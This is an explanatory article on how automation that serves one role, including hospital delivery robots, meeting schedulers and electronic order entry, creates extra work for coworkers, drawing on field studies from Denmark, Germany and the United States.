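# How workplace automation that serves one role shifts work onto coworkers

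## What does it mean for automation to shift work onto coworkers?

Workplace automation shifts work onto coworkers when a machine or program saves time for the person it serves but creates new tasks for other people, who may have to load it, keep its data up to date, correct its output or wait for it. The system can be a robot that carries supplies around a hospital, a program that writes the staff rota, or an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks for a user by acting in software or sending messages to people. Researchers were describing the effect in offices by the late 1980s, when networks had linked enough desktop computers for whole groups to share a program.

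### The meeting scheduler

In an early description of this shift, *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, Grudin (1988) used a feature for arranging meetings to explain why software for groups kept disappointing the companies that paid to develop it. CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people work together through computers. The person calling a meeting types in a list of names, and the program checks each person's electronic calendar, finds an hour when everyone is free and sends out the proposed time.

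Automatic meeting scheduling works only if everyone on the list keeps an electronic calendar and lets the program fill the gaps in it. Field data from Susan Ehrlich, on which Grudin relied, showed that the people who kept such calendars were mostly managers and executives, and that their secretaries usually maintained them. So when a manager called a meeting with subordinates, the program treated their days as empty and booked a time that conflicted with appointments it had no record of. The feature would have benefited the manager, but it required subordinates to maintain calendars they had no other use for, and few of them did.

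The first of Grudin's three explanations for failures of this kind was a mismatch between those who benefit and those who do the work. Tools other than calendars had the same problem. A spoken comment attached to a document is quick for the speaker, but the listener cannot skim it and has to type any proposed change into the text. Project-management software gives the project manager an overview only if everyone else enters what happened in meetings and on the telephone. Developers focused on the manager's display, although the extra work was in the data entry. Email did not have this problem because nearly everyone both sends and receives it, so the people who do the work also benefit.

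Managers' intuition about group software was also unreliable. The people who decided which software to develop had mostly learned their trade on word processors and spreadsheets, where if a manager likes a feature, other users probably will too. With group software, the same manager sees what a feature would do for other managers but overlooks the work it would create for everybody else. Conversely, a feature that would help the whole group but put some burden on the manager may never get built.

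Finally, developers learned little from the failures because group software is hard to evaluate. A researcher can learn most of what matters about how someone uses a spreadsheet by watching them for an hour. A group's habits take days or weeks to become apparent, and they depend on rank, motive and office politics, which a laboratory cannot reproduce. Even in the field, it is easier to establish that a system failed than why.

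Grudin's argument rests on cases, some of them second-hand, and he did not time anybody's work. It also concerns a system that failed. The scheduler went unused because people could decline the extra work, but hospital and warehouse staff often can't. Grudin drew that distinction himself six years later in *Groupware and Social Dynamics*. An organisation that has bought an expensive system expects to reorganise around it, so it rewrites job descriptions, trains people and hires staff to enter the data. It will not do this for a minor add-on. The mismatch between who does the work and who benefits, which leaves a cheap calendar feature unused, can therefore persist for years in an expensive system because management has made the extra work part of someone's job.

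### The argument thirty years on

The 1994 article expanded the three explanations into eight challenges for developers of such software, known in the trade as "groupware". It kept the mismatch between who does the work and who benefits, poor intuition, and difficult evaluation, and added five others: nearly everyone has to take part, the software can disrupt unspoken social rules, it has to handle exceptions, people use some group features too rarely to notice them, and developers have to get a workplace to adopt the product.

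In *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, Duckert and Bjørn checked the list against fieldwork from 2023. Over about 130 hours and 50 meetings in all, they observed one department in each of two companies with offices in Denmark, an IT firm with 1,700 employees and an entertainment group with 6,600. The main arguments behind six of the challenges still held, including the mismatch between who does the work and who benefits. They reworded the other two. Staff could now adapt the software to exceptions themselves, but had to reconfigure it constantly. Group features, once rarely used, had become so pervasive that people had to protect their own attention.

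Their clearest example of the mismatch is a project meeting with four people in a room and two at home. When the loudspeaker failed, someone went down six floors for another cable, which didn't help. After ten minutes the group switched from the room's equipment to a laptop, turning its sound on and off depending on who was speaking. The camera showed only the end of the table. The people at home had to repeat themselves and could do almost nothing to fix the problems. Afterwards the project manager set aside an extra 15 minutes before every meeting for testing and carried a spare speaker, microphone and camera. A video call automates very little, but it follows the same pattern as the scheduler, because it saves some people a journey while others do the work needed to make it function.

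Duckert and Bjørn studied only two departments of office workers, and because they sorted their observations under Grudin's headings, they were more likely to find his challenges again. The study is good evidence that the mismatch persists in offices where everyone adopted the software long ago, but it cannot show how common the mismatch is or how many hours workers lose to it.

### Who is who

The *deploying user* is the person or role whose task the system performs and whose instructions it follows. With the scheduler, that is whoever calls the meeting. The *buyer* is the manager or organisation that chooses and pays for the system, often someone other than the deploying user. An *affected coworker* is someone whose work changes because of the system, although nobody deployed it to serve them. *Shifted work* means the tasks, waiting, interruptions or risk that a system moves from one role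 to another or creates for another role.

The last part of that definition matters because the new chore is often different from the one that went away. Duckert and Bjørn recount that before shared calendars, scheduling a meeting meant calling round to ask who was free, which was often a secretary's job. The electronic calendar largely eliminated those calls, but salespeople who had never planned the meetings now had to enter their appointments twice, once on the computer and once in the paper calendar they carried. They also lost some control over their own time.

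Whether someone is a buyer, deploying user or affected coworker depends on the situation. A department head who pays for scheduling software and also calls the meetings is both buyer and deploying user, but becomes an affected coworker when a colleague uses the software to book an hour of the head's time.

### Invisible work and articulation work

The extra typing would probably not have appeared in any plan for the new calendar. Sociologists call labour that is overlooked in this way invisible work. Kaplan Daniels (1987), in *Invisible Work*, argued that people usually count only paid activity as work, so much of what women do goes unseen and loses standing. *Mechanisms of invisibility*, a later review of the literature, credits Daniels with coining the term, originally for women's unpaid housework and volunteering. According to the review, scholars have since applied it to so many kinds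 of labour that they no longer agree on what it means. For paid workplaces, invisible work can be defined more narrowly as work that an organisation needs but does not record, staff or recognise.

The term *articulation work* comes from a different line of research. Strauss (1988), in *The Articulation of Project Work*, used it for the specifics of fitting tasks and sequences of tasks together so that the whole project keeps flowing. In one of his examples, a mountaineering expedition, someone has to match the equipment to the terrain, recruit people who can climb ice or read the local weather, and rearrange who does what when conditions change. Strauss called this explicit articulation work when people hold a position for it. Secretaries on research projects do much of it implicitly, and he described them as heroic coordinators whom people value but rarely celebrate.

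Articulation work and invisible work overlap but are not the same. A paid project coordinator does visible articulation work, and plenty of invisible work is not coordination. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, gives the example of telephone operators, whose employers regarded their job as routine enough to script second by second. But when callers said that their heating was off and they did not know whom to call, the operators worked it out for them.

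Star and Strauss (1999) went further in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, arguing that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators count is negotiable. The podcast Talking About Organizations describes three combinations in its notes on the article. The product may be visible while the worker is not, as with a clean house and the domestic worker who cleans it. The worker may be visible while the product is not, as with a nurse on a ward whose activities fade into the background of medical care. Both may be invisible, as can happen when managers see only a table of figures.

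Nardi observed that when an organisation changes its technology, planners reorganise the work they can see and allow no time or staff for the work nobody has noticed. She blamed this in part for the closure of Apple's company library. Shortly before the cuts, an executive who toured the library asked whether the engineers shouldn't already know everything the librarians were finding for them. A plan for automation can go wrong in the same way if it counts the hours saved by the user who deploys it but omits the new chores for coworkers. Making this work visible can also cause problems, because staff quietly rearrange schedules and smooth over small failures, and some of that becomes impossible once a manager can see every step.

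### Job loss, faster work and surveillance

Automation can leave coworkers worse off in ways that involve no shifted work, and studies of one harm are poor evidence for another.

Shifted work is different from job loss, though one change can cause both. Grudin described an organisation where a new voice-messaging system failed at first because too few people used it. Top management then forced people to use it by removing the receptionists who had been taking messages. The receptionists lost their posts, and the work shifted to everyone else, who now had to collect their own messages. Some of the system's early critics even came to appreciate it.

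*Work intensification* is a faster pace or heavier load within one role's own job. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) refers to Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, in which a worker struggles to keep up with a relentless assembly line. If the line speeds up, the worker does more of the same job, but none of the extra work comes from a colleague.

Surveillance changes who can see employees' work. At one company Grudin heard about, employees who reported a priority problem in the work-management system began to receive automatic requests for progress reports that would go to the chief executive. They stopped reporting problems. When the system flagged their silence to an administrator, they wrote programs that occasionally opened files and changed the dates, which stopped the alerts.

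A single system can do all of these things at once, as the last case suggests, since the employees' defensive programming was itself extra work. Qin and Cheon argue that research on cooperative work has mostly studied horizontal relations, meaning how workers coordinate with one another, and has neglected the vertical relation between labour and the people who own and manage the business. This distinction helps sort the effects of automation. Intensification and surveillance are vertical. Shifted work can involve both relations. One colleague saves time and another loses it, but the user who deploys the system may have had no more say in it than the affected coworker. If a buyer installs a system and does not staff the work it creates, a dispute between doctors and nurses over who should do that work is partly a dispute with the buyer.

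### Counting minutes role by role

The simplest way to look for shifted work is to draw up a separate account for each role:

net minutes for a role = minutes removed − minutes added

In a hypothetical example, a hospital ward installs a system that saves its one doctor 60 minutes per shift. Three nurses each spend 10 minutes per shift giving the system information and correcting its mistakes.

| Role | People | Minutes removed, each | Minutes added, each | Net per person | Net for the role |
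|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1 | 60 | 0 | +60 | +60 |
| Nurse | 3 | 0 | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| Whole ward | 4 | | | | +30 |

The doctor saves 60 minutes per shift and each of the three nurses loses 10, so the ward saves half an hour overall. An evaluation that reports only this total leaves out the nurses' loss. Timing only the doctor is worse, because the result is 60 minutes saved however many nurses there are. With six nurses the ward would break even, and with seven it would lose time on every shift.

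Grudin described a hypothetical program that takes an hour a week from each member of a group and saves one person an hour. In a group of eight, that is a net loss of seven hours a week. He then asked whether it would matter if that person were the group's manager, or the vice president of research and development. An organisation that values time by salary may well decide that it does. In the invented ward, if the doctor's minute costs three times as much as a nurse's, the ward's gain rises from 30 minutes to the equivalent of 150 nurse-minutes, but each nurse still loses 10 minutes.

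The ward could fix this, since the doctor gains an hour and the nurses lose only half an hour, but the net saving doesn't guarantee that it will. The doctor could take over some of the nurses' other tasks, or the hospital could pay for more nursing time. Grudin recommended minimizing the extra work, rewarding the people who do it, or building in something useful to them.

Minutes are also only one indicator in Star and Strauss's sense, whether they come from a stopwatch, a survey or a computer log. Ten one-minute interruptions while a nurse is preparing drugs add up to the same total as ten extra minutes at the end of a shift, but they are more stressful and more likely to lead to a mistake. Some shifted work adds almost nothing to the total. If the invented system drafts the doctor's orders and a nurse has to catch its errors, the check may take only a few seconds. The entry in the table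 stays at 10 minutes even when the nurse misses an error and may have to answer for it.

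## What do hospital delivery robots ask of the staff around them?

Hospitals move meals, linen, drugs, blood samples and rubbish between departments all day, and nurses, porters and kitchen staff do much of the carrying. A delivery robot is a wheeled machine that makes the trip for them. It navigates by a stored map of the building, stops for or steers around people its sensors detect, and carries its load in drawers, in a cabinet or on a cart it tows. Hospitals buy these robots to free staff time spent walking for other work, or to spare staff from pushing heavy carts. People still do most of the other work involved in a delivery.

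### One delivery from the staff's side

The hospital in Sønderborg, in southern Denmark, had two robots that hauled carts of dishes and cutlery through the basement. Its deputy kitchen manager described an errand in seven steps, which amount to the robot driving to the cart, hooking on to it and bringing it back. Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, followed a robot on the same kind of errand and counted 28 steps.

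Many of the extra steps were encounters with other people. The robot stopped when a porter drove too close. It set off again, but a healthcare worker came out in front of it and it stopped again, flashing its lights and repeating "Please step back!" It blocked the narrow corridor for five minutes, holding up the healthcare worker and a kitchen worker with a cart of hot meals for patients. Later, another porter had to drive behind the robot at its slow pace. Several of these steps were known to only two of the 16 kitchen staff Tornbjerg Eriksen interviewed.

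Staff have to load a delivery robot before it leaves. At Odense University Hospital, the robot stands in the corridor until a laboratory technologist puts blood samples in it. Staff also have to keep its route clear. At the hospital in Sønderborg, they left boxes and containers in the basement corridors without knowing that these would stop a robot, which might then stand there until its battery ran down. The hospital marked out robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots often left them to get around people and trucks.

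Staff also have to share lifts with the robots. An Odense robot waits outside until nobody has used the lift for 15 seconds, then takes control of it, and nobody else can choose a floor until the robot has finished its ride. The robot parks in the middle of the lift, so a person on foot can squeeze in beside it, but a colleague with a trolley has to wait.

Someone has to unload the robot when it arrives. The Odense technologists unlock the cabinet with a smartphone fixed to the robot and take the samples out. In Sønderborg the robots could not fit into a lift with a cart attached, so they left each cart at a basement "Robot Garage" and kitchen staff took it the rest of the way. Robots also need looking after between trips. When a hospital in Munich tried one, the manufacturer trained ward staff to clean it, refill it, deal with error messages and handle emergencies.

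When one of the Sønderborg robots broke down, kitchen staff also had to find it and steer it back with a joystick. If the joystick failed, they connected a phone to the robot's Wi-Fi and steered it from the developer's website. If that was too difficult, they rang the developers, who could not always solve the problem straight away. Some manufacturers do more of this themselves. Yardi's *Medical Robots*, a company blog, quotes the maker of the TUG robot as saying that it resolves all but three per cent of problems remotely, and that for the rest it sends a hospital employee to move the robot or whatever is blocking it. How much work this leaves for staff depends on how often the robots get stuck.

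### The same robot on two kinds of ward

How much staff mind these jobs depends on what else they are doing. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) did an ethnographic study of an autonomous delivery robot in one hospital, observing staff at work and talking to them. Staff on the post-partum units, which look after women who have just given birth, fitted the robot into their routine and social life. On the medical units, the robot disrupted the work and staff resisted it.

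The robot was TUG, a box-shaped machine from the American firm Aethon that travels along corridors and in lifts and announces when it has arrived. A New Scientist report on the study, reposted in Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, quotes some of the staff. One post-natal worker called the robot "my buddy". A member of the nursing staff on the cancer ward recalled threatening to kick it in the camera when it kept announcing its arrival during a phone call. Some staff did kick it. Others complained that they stood aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on".

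Mutlu and Forlizzi attributed the trouble on the medical units to a low tolerance for interruptions, a mismatch between the burden the robot seemed to put on staff and the benefit it gave them, and breakdowns where traffic and clutter blocked its path. Patients' needs underlay all three problems because they shaped the pace of work on each unit. According to Boinot's (2010) short summary of the research, *A robot as a co-worker?*, oncology staff dealt with critical situations and often had to drop a task to take a patient to the operating room. The robot came at fixed hours and could not make its delivery unless somebody was there to load linen into its tray. Emergencies were less common on the post-natal unit, so work was easier to schedule. The unit also had a maintenance worker who did not have to move patients and was always there to load the linen.

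On the post-natal unit, that maintenance worker had time to load the linen, whereas in oncology the job competed with taking a patient to surgery. Loading a tray presumably takes about as long on either ward, so a table of minutes like the one for the invented ward would show the same entry for both and miss this difference in burden.

Forlizzi gave another explanation, which has less to do with who did the work. In Scienceline's *Artificial (emotional) intelligence* (2013), Forlizzi said that caregivers on a cancer ward cursed and kicked a transport robot because they projected the stress of their surroundings onto it, while people on the maternity ward decorated and serenaded it. Mutlu advised designers to give robots more suitable social behaviour, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that Aethon was using the findings to improve TUG. A robot that could tell when a nurse was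 on the telephone would have removed one of the irritations, but someone would still have had to load it.

The robot and the hospital were the same, so a bad robot can't fully explain the difference. Patients, workload, clutter and the availability of a loader all differed together, so the study can't show which mattered most. It also relied on the burdens and benefits that staff perceived, and timing the work might have given different results.

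Staff can also change their minds about a robot. In 2011 a small Swedish hospital tried out RobCab, a robot that carried blood samples from an orthopaedic ward. *Hospital robot at work* (Ljungblad, Kotrbova and colleagues, 2012) describes four ways staff might see such a robot: as an alien, a machine, a worker or a work partner. Someone who worked more closely with it could move from one view to another. According to Scienceline, the nurses at first saw RobCab as a potential obstacle, but later accepted it because it took over a simple chore and left them more time for individual patients.

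RobCab inconvenienced everyone else in the corridor. It reacted slowly when a person stood in its way, so people could not tell whether it was going to move. There were some traffic jams, and eventually people kept well away from it, on a ward where many patients had just had surgery. Ljungblad concluded that designers have to consider patients, cleaners and visitors as well as the staff who send the robot. Scienceline gives no figures for the time the nurses gained or the time other people lost, so the two can't be compared.

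### Three Danish hospitals

The Sønderborg hospital shows more clearly whose work the robots eased and who took on extra work as a result. It installed them in 2016 to spare kitchen staff heavy pushing and pulling, so the kitchen staff are the deploying users. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, reported part of the fieldwork later used in the thesis. They interviewed 26 employees in May 2020, including the 16 from the kitchen, observed the robots and had the kitchen staff show them round.

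Eight of the 16 kitchen staff were doing the robots' tasks themselves because they felt they could not rely on the robots. A tablet showed where each robot was but not what it was doing. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup concluded that the staff had become caretakers for machines that were supposed to take care of tasks for them. This extra work fell on the staff who deployed the robots, so it should not be counted as work shifted onto another role. Not everyone in the kitchen was worse off, because the robots could spare staff physical strain even when they saved no time. One of the younger workers said that the older staff, who mostly had the morning shift, used the robots a lot because the carts were heavy, while the younger staff tended to fetch the carts themselves because it was quicker.

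The robots were of no use to the porters, who drove trucks along the same narrow corridors and could seldom get past them. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. This gave the kitchen staff even less reason to trust the robots, and when one stopped, they could not tell whether it had a fault or someone had interfered with it. A kitchen worker thought the porters also felt threatened, because moving the food trolleys had once been their job. The hospital had given that job to the kitchen, which had passed it on to the robots.

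At Aabenraa, a hospital under the same management, eight robots shared the lifts and corridors with staff. Building work had put most of them out of action when Tornbjerg Eriksen visited, so her account relies mainly on 15 interviews. The programmers had allowed only one robot at a time into areas such as the kitchen, so robots often waited in the corridor for one another. Staff took this for a fault and rang the technician, who said the problem usually solved itself after ten minutes. Porters pressed the emergency stop so that they could use the lifts.

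When the robots ran late, the dirty dishes were late too. One staff member said that a whole day's dishes could be left for the one person who came in for the evening, who could not manage them all. The work moved between daytime and evening staff in the same group, so a comparison of roles would miss it.

The deployment in Odense went much better. Two robots, Hubot and Hubot2, carried blood samples to the laboratory and covered seven or eight kilometres in a working day. Tornbjerg Eriksen followed them and interviewed 20 laboratory technologists, who found them easy to use and decorated Hubot for Christmas. The technologists could have ordered a porter instead, but they thought it more efficient to use the robots than to overburden the porters. If they were right, the porters benefited from a system that nobody had deployed for them, though the evidence for this comes from the technologists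 rather than the porters.

The hospital's technical manager had built the robots himself from ready-made mobile bases and spare parts. He watched them on a screen, a tablet and a phone, and made it a rule to start on any fault within five minutes. He estimated that he could fix 95 per cent of problems from his phone, and sometimes did so from Italy. The robots still needed rescuing, but the work fell to one person who knew the machines and considered it his job. This suited everybody else but left the service dependent on him.

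A woman who delivered the hospital's mail had several times found her scooter knocked over and her letters scattered along the corridor. Witnesses told her that the smaller robot had done it. She complained to the children's hospital, where the robot started its rounds, but it kept happening. The robots could not detect objects below a certain height. Even the technical manager did not know about the problem until Tornbjerg Eriksen told him, and he immediately reprogrammed the robot to keep away from the walls where the scooter had been hit. The mail worker had been complaining to the wrong people, and because she did not use the robots, a survey of their satisfied users would never have uncovered the problem.

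| | Sønderborg | Aabenraa | Odense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 2, pulling kitchen carts | 8, pulling kitchen carts | 2, carrying blood samples |
| Deploying users | Kitchen staff | Kitchen staff | Laboratory technologists |
| Who dealt with breakdowns | Kitchen staff, with the developers on the telephone | A technician who had other duties | The technical manager who built the robots |
| Affected coworkers | Porters stuck behind robots | Porters waiting for lifts | The mail worker and people waiting for lifts |

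Tornbjerg Eriksen attributes Odense's success mainly to having one person clearly responsible for the robots and to running them in wide corridors. The technical manager had tested a robot in the Odense basement, where trucks drive fast, and decided it would not work there. Both explanations are plausible, but the hospitals also differed in their robots, loads and staff, and three sites are too few to separate the causes. None of this fieldwork totalled the minutes each role gained and lost.

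### A seven-month trial in Munich

Warmbein and Sehn (2025) came closer to measuring the effect in a trial at the university hospital in Munich. They tested a robot called JEEVES on a nuclear medicine ward, where patients receive radioactive treatments and stay isolated in their rooms for 48 hours. Its maker had designed it as a travelling minibar for hotels, with four refrigerated drawers. Patients used a phone app to ask for water, towels, cool packs or toothbrushes, and the robot brought them. The app sent other requests to a nurse or a service assistant.

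The study included 16 nurses and two service assistants, who had no nursing training and fetched drinks, food and towels. The researchers measured the ward as it was in the first month, added the app in the second and added the robot in the third. Every three or four weeks, an observer accompanied one nurse per shift for six shifts and recorded each walk as short, medium or long. The staff on those shifts also rated their workload, including stress, on a 20-point scale.

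The researchers found no direct effect on walking distance or stress. The observers recorded 3,444 walks, and 67 per cent of them were shorter than ten metres. The proportion of these short walks rose somewhat over the months, but the only statistically significant difference was between the month with the app alone and the last month of supervised robot use. Neither month differed significantly from the period before any technology arrived. The 172 questionnaires showed no trend in stress either. The median was 3 at the start, 5.5 in the last supervised month and 2.5 in the month after that. Nurses' radiation doses did not change.

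The robot had little to do. Over six months patients made 657 requests through the app, about 25 a week, and some of those went to staff instead. Until the last month the robot ran only under supervision, with operators on the ward from eight or nine in the morning until six in the evening, Tuesday to Sunday, or up to 60 hours a week. The operators were there for safety during the trial, and a hospital using the robot routinely would not keep them. But if they dealt with small problems unnoticed, they spared the ward staff the work of rescuing the robot. Only the final month, when operators were on site solely for emergencies, came close to normal use.

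The ward staff also took on new work, explaining the technology to patients and installing the app on their phones. Patients stayed for three to five days, so staff always had new ones to set up. Warmbein and Sehn acknowledge that this work might replace a familiar source of stress with an unfamiliar one, but they did not time it separately.

The researchers point out that because they observed one nurse per shift, they could not determine how the staff divided the tasks. This is a serious gap in the evidence on shifted work. Fetching towels was mainly the service assistants' job, so any time saved might well have been theirs, but the walking data came from nurses. The questionnaire results compare shifts with and without an assistant, but do not compare nurses with assistants. Stress was higher when an assistant was present, but assistants worked on weekdays, when patients arrived and left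 and doctors prescribed new treatments, which could also explain the difference. The finding of no effect is therefore credible for nurses' walking on a quiet, carefully scheduled ward, but it provides little evidence on whether work moved between nurses and assistants there, and none for busy wards.

### Fourteen robots at MultiCare

MultiCare, which runs 13 hospitals in Washington State, introduced a delivery robot called Moxi in 2023. Moxi weighs 300 pounds, stands five feet tall and has storage compartments and an arm to operate doors and lift buttons. MultiCare had as many as 14 of them in five hospitals, carrying supplies, medication and samples so that nurses could stay with their patients.

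Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital, told Proof News (*Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*) that the delivery robot Moxi often got lost, called for help at lift buttons and moved back and forth between lift doors, unable to tell which to take. If something blocked its charging spot, it spun in circles. Eventually a human handler had to accompany it, and the nurses joked about why they needed a robot if a person was always with it. Lapkin and her colleagues would not give it blood samples, because if it got lost between floors the blood might reach the laboratory too late to use. They would then have had to draw more blood from patients in critical condition, delaying their care. The hospital already had a pneumatic tube system for sending small items between floors, and one nurse said they mostly used Moxi to send candy.

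The robot saved no work for the nurses who would not use it, but it did not add much either. They kept carrying the samples or putting them in the tube. The extra work fell on the handler, and sometimes on people who happened to be in the way. A nurse at Tacoma General, another MultiCare hospital, said Moxi had wedged a colleague into the corner of a lift. The colleague had to ride up to the robot's floor, wait for it to get out and then go back down.

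Good Samaritan got rid of its robots in July 2024, and Tacoma General in August 2025. Management at Tacoma General wrote in an email that use of the robots "was not extensive". Scott Thompson, a spokesperson for MultiCare, told Proof News that the organisation regularly explores new approaches, including this pilot, and had learned what worked and what needed adjusting. But he told Nurse.org that the cost did not match the robots' usage, according to its article *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*.

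Andrea Thomaz, the head of Diligent Robotics, which makes Moxi, replied that MultiCare had been an important early partner and helped the company improve how its robots use lifts. She said tubes carry small, urgent items between fixed points, while Moxi is for bulkier loads and rounds with several stops. The company had also kept engineers at the hospitals for an extended period. If the handler was one of them, Diligent was paying for the rescue work, and MultiCare would have had to take it over or go without it once they left. Neither Lapkin nor Thomaz says whether the handler was one of these engineers.

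The evidence against Moxi is limited and comes from a few nurses at two hospitals, some of them anonymous. One of those nurses said the robot arrived during contract negotiations, when staff were asking for extra nurses to cover their breaks, so it became a symbol of where the money was going. The nurses' union later published a mock obituary for it. Stephanie Jesso, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, looked at Reddit posts and found 19 users who said they had worked with Moxi, all of whom were negative about it. But people with a complaint are more likely to post, and 19 is a small number for a robot in more than 25 hospital systems. Proof News asked 14 other hospitals that had deployed Moxi whether they were still using it. Five confirmed that they were, and the rest didn't reply.

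Management confirmed that staff made little use of the robots. It is unclear how typical MultiCare was, and nobody has published how many hours the handler spent on the robots.

Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out a drawback that would not have appeared in those hours anyway. A nurse walking down a corridor may notice a patient struggling, hear someone gasping or see a dangerous reading on a monitor. This work is invisible because the hospital records only the errand, and when a robot makes the trip, no nurse is walking by to do it.

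### Hours saved, and whose hours

Other hospitals report that delivery robots helped. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) summarises several of these reports. Summerfield and colleagues (2011) found that an academic medical centre processed and delivered drugs faster with TUG robots. Tietze and McBride (2020) reported on pilots of the Moxi robot at three teaching hospitals for the American Nurses Association. At one hospital, average deliveries rose significantly over four weeks, and the signs identifying patients at risk of falling came to match the electronic records completely. Marshall (2022), writing for an association of nurse leaders, reported that Moxi delivered medication four times faster than staff said deliveries had taken before.

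These benefits are real if they hold up, and a patient waiting for a drug may care more about getting it than about who carried it. But none of these results measures staff time. Robots can make more deliveries while staff at either end do more loading and unloading. Marshall's comparison also has no timed baseline and relies on what Georgadarellis and colleagues call anecdotal evidence from staff.

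Georgadarellis and colleagues watched nurses in one large New England hospital for 53 hours and listed 78 barriers to introducing robots. They found few robots in use and did not test one. One barrier was that nobody is clearly responsible for shared equipment. The emergency department had spent $23,000 tethering its cables so that nurses could not take them away, but within about two weeks someone had cut many of them free with surgical shears. A nurse educator explained that nurses put their current patient first, even when this makes things harder for other nurses. A shared robot would depend on these nurses to leave it charged, clean and clear of obstructions for the next user. Georgadarellis and colleagues concluded that current robots are best suited to background work that does not compete with bedside care.

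Robinson (2024) writes that the Moxi robot saved nursing staff at two Illinois hospitals almost 9,500 hours over ten months. The figure comes from a case study by Diligent Robotics, which sells the robot. It would be far more useful alongside the hours that people spent loading and helping the robots.

The other estimate comes from Froedtert Hospital in Wisconsin, where TUG robots take rubbish, linen and medical waste to the sanitation dock, the kind of background work that Georgadarellis and colleagues have in mind. According to Health Facilities Management, the robots made more than 78,000 deliveries and covered more than 9,700 miles in 2024. The director of the department that uses them divided the miles by a walking speed of three miles an hour and calculated that the sanitation team had 3,233 hours to spend on other things. The estimate covers one team's walking and assumes that a person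 would have walked every mile.

A fairer figure would be the *released staff time*, which is the staff minutes a system saves minus the staff minutes spent supporting it.

The estimated saving of 3,233 hours over 78,000 deliveries is about two and a half minutes per delivery. Loading a cart would not reduce that saving if a person had to load it anyway. But the saving would shrink if staff in any department had to wait for a lift that a robot had taken over, clear a robot's path or free one that was stuck. The estimate does not subtract time spent on these tasks, or the hours spent teaching other staff how to behave around the robots, which Froedtert's sanitation team has led.

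The robots could still easily save work overall, since pushing waste through a hospital is heavy work and a robot that runs smoothly may hardly disturb anyone. But the average saving at Froedtert is only two and a half minutes per delivery. The robot that blocked the basement corridor in Sønderborg held up two people for five minutes each, which would cancel the average saving from four Froedtert deliveries.

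## How have electronic health records moved work between doctors, nurses and clerks?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which hospital and clinic staff record and read patient information. It changes who writes that information down and who has to look for it. Many EHRs include computerized provider order entry (CPOE), in which clinicians enter orders for drugs, tests and treatment directly instead of leaving a written order for someone else to process.

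American hospitals adopted EHRs quickly after Congress passed a law in 2009 to encourage it. The number of hospitals using them rose eightfold in six years, according to *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, and by 2019 nine in ten used a government-certified system. Hospital staff cannot opt out once the pharmacy fills only electronic drug orders.

### One drug order on paper and on screen

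Suppose a doctor on a ward round decides that a patient needs an antibiotic. Hospitals differ in the details, but these people typically handle the order in turn.

| Step | On paper | With CPOE |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The doctor writes the order by hand or dictates it to a nurse | The doctor finds the patient and the drug on the screen, fills in the required fields and responds to any alerts |
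| Transcribing | A ward clerk or nurse copies the order onto the medication record and sends a copy to the pharmacy | The software sends the order to the pharmacy and the medication record |
| Checking | A pharmacist checks the drug and dose, and a nurse checks the copy | The software looks for known interactions between drugs, and a pharmacist still checks the order |
| Clarifying | The pharmacist or nurse rings the doctor about bad handwriting or missing details | The pharmacist or nurse rings about orders that are legible but look wrong |
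| Chasing | The clerk or nurse finds out what has happened to a missing sheet or drug | The nurse keeps looking for new orders on the screen, and rings the doctor if an electronic step is incomplete |

With computerized provider order entry (CPOE), nobody has to decipher or copy a doctor's handwritten order, but the doctor has to complete every field. On paper, the doctor can write only a drug and a dose, and a clerk who knows the ward can fill in the usual times.

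Niazkhani (2009), in *A Fit between Clinical Workflow and Health Care Information Systems*, reviewed 51 publications on how computerized provider order entry (CPOE) affects work on hospital wards. Commonly reported advantages were legible orders, remote access and faster processing. Common complaints were that the software was slow and awkward, and that it fixed in advance how tasks and staff should relate.

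Designers may divide work differently from the hospital staff who use their systems. Medical Xpress (2019) reported on nine months of interviews and observations at one of Saudi Arabia's biggest hospitals, in Riyadh, during the introduction of a computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system. The system was designed for doctors rather than nurses to enter orders, which clashed with existing practice on wards where doctors regarded themselves as the thinkers.

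The effect on nurses also depends on what the software replaces. Niazkhani surveyed nurses at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam before and after the hospital replaced two different paper systems with one computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system. The new process for handling drugs resembled one of the paper systems but was completely different from the other, so some nurses had much more to relearn than others.

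Staff have to coordinate to carry out even a correct order. *Effects of CPOE on ICU Workflow*, an observational study of an intensive care team, found that hospital policies meant to make computerized provider order entry (CPOE) safer and more flexible increased the team's coordination work. The study attributed this partly to a design that treated carrying out an order as a simple sequence of steps. This extra coordination, called articulation work, falls on the whole team rather than on whoever typed the order.

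### Doctors take over the typing

Unlike Grudin's meeting scheduler, CPOE also moved work up the hierarchy, from clerks and other support staff to doctors.

In *Types of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2006), Campbell, Sittig and colleagues catalogued problems that hospitals had not planned for. They sorted 79 examples from an expert panel into categories, then revised the categories to fit another 245 from fieldwork. The fieldwork took place at five hospitals that were already using computerized order entry successfully (three in Boston, one in Indianapolis and one in Burlington, North Carolina). Between August 2004 and April 2005, they observed 142 people for 390 hours and formally interviewed 32.

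The most common of the nine categories was more or new work for clinicians. Doctors had to enter information the software required, respond to alerts and deal with several passwords. Disruption to workflow came second, followed by never-ending demands for equipment, maintenance and training. Rarer categories included new kinds of error, such as clicking the name next to the correct one in a list of patients.

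The category includes some shifted work, such as entering details that a clerk used to fill in, but also work intensification, such as dismissing alerts. It ranks first by number of examples rather than by minutes, so it may not have taken the most staff time. Campbell and colleagues did not analyse the unintended benefits further, because they were looking for problems that hospitals needed to prevent or fix.

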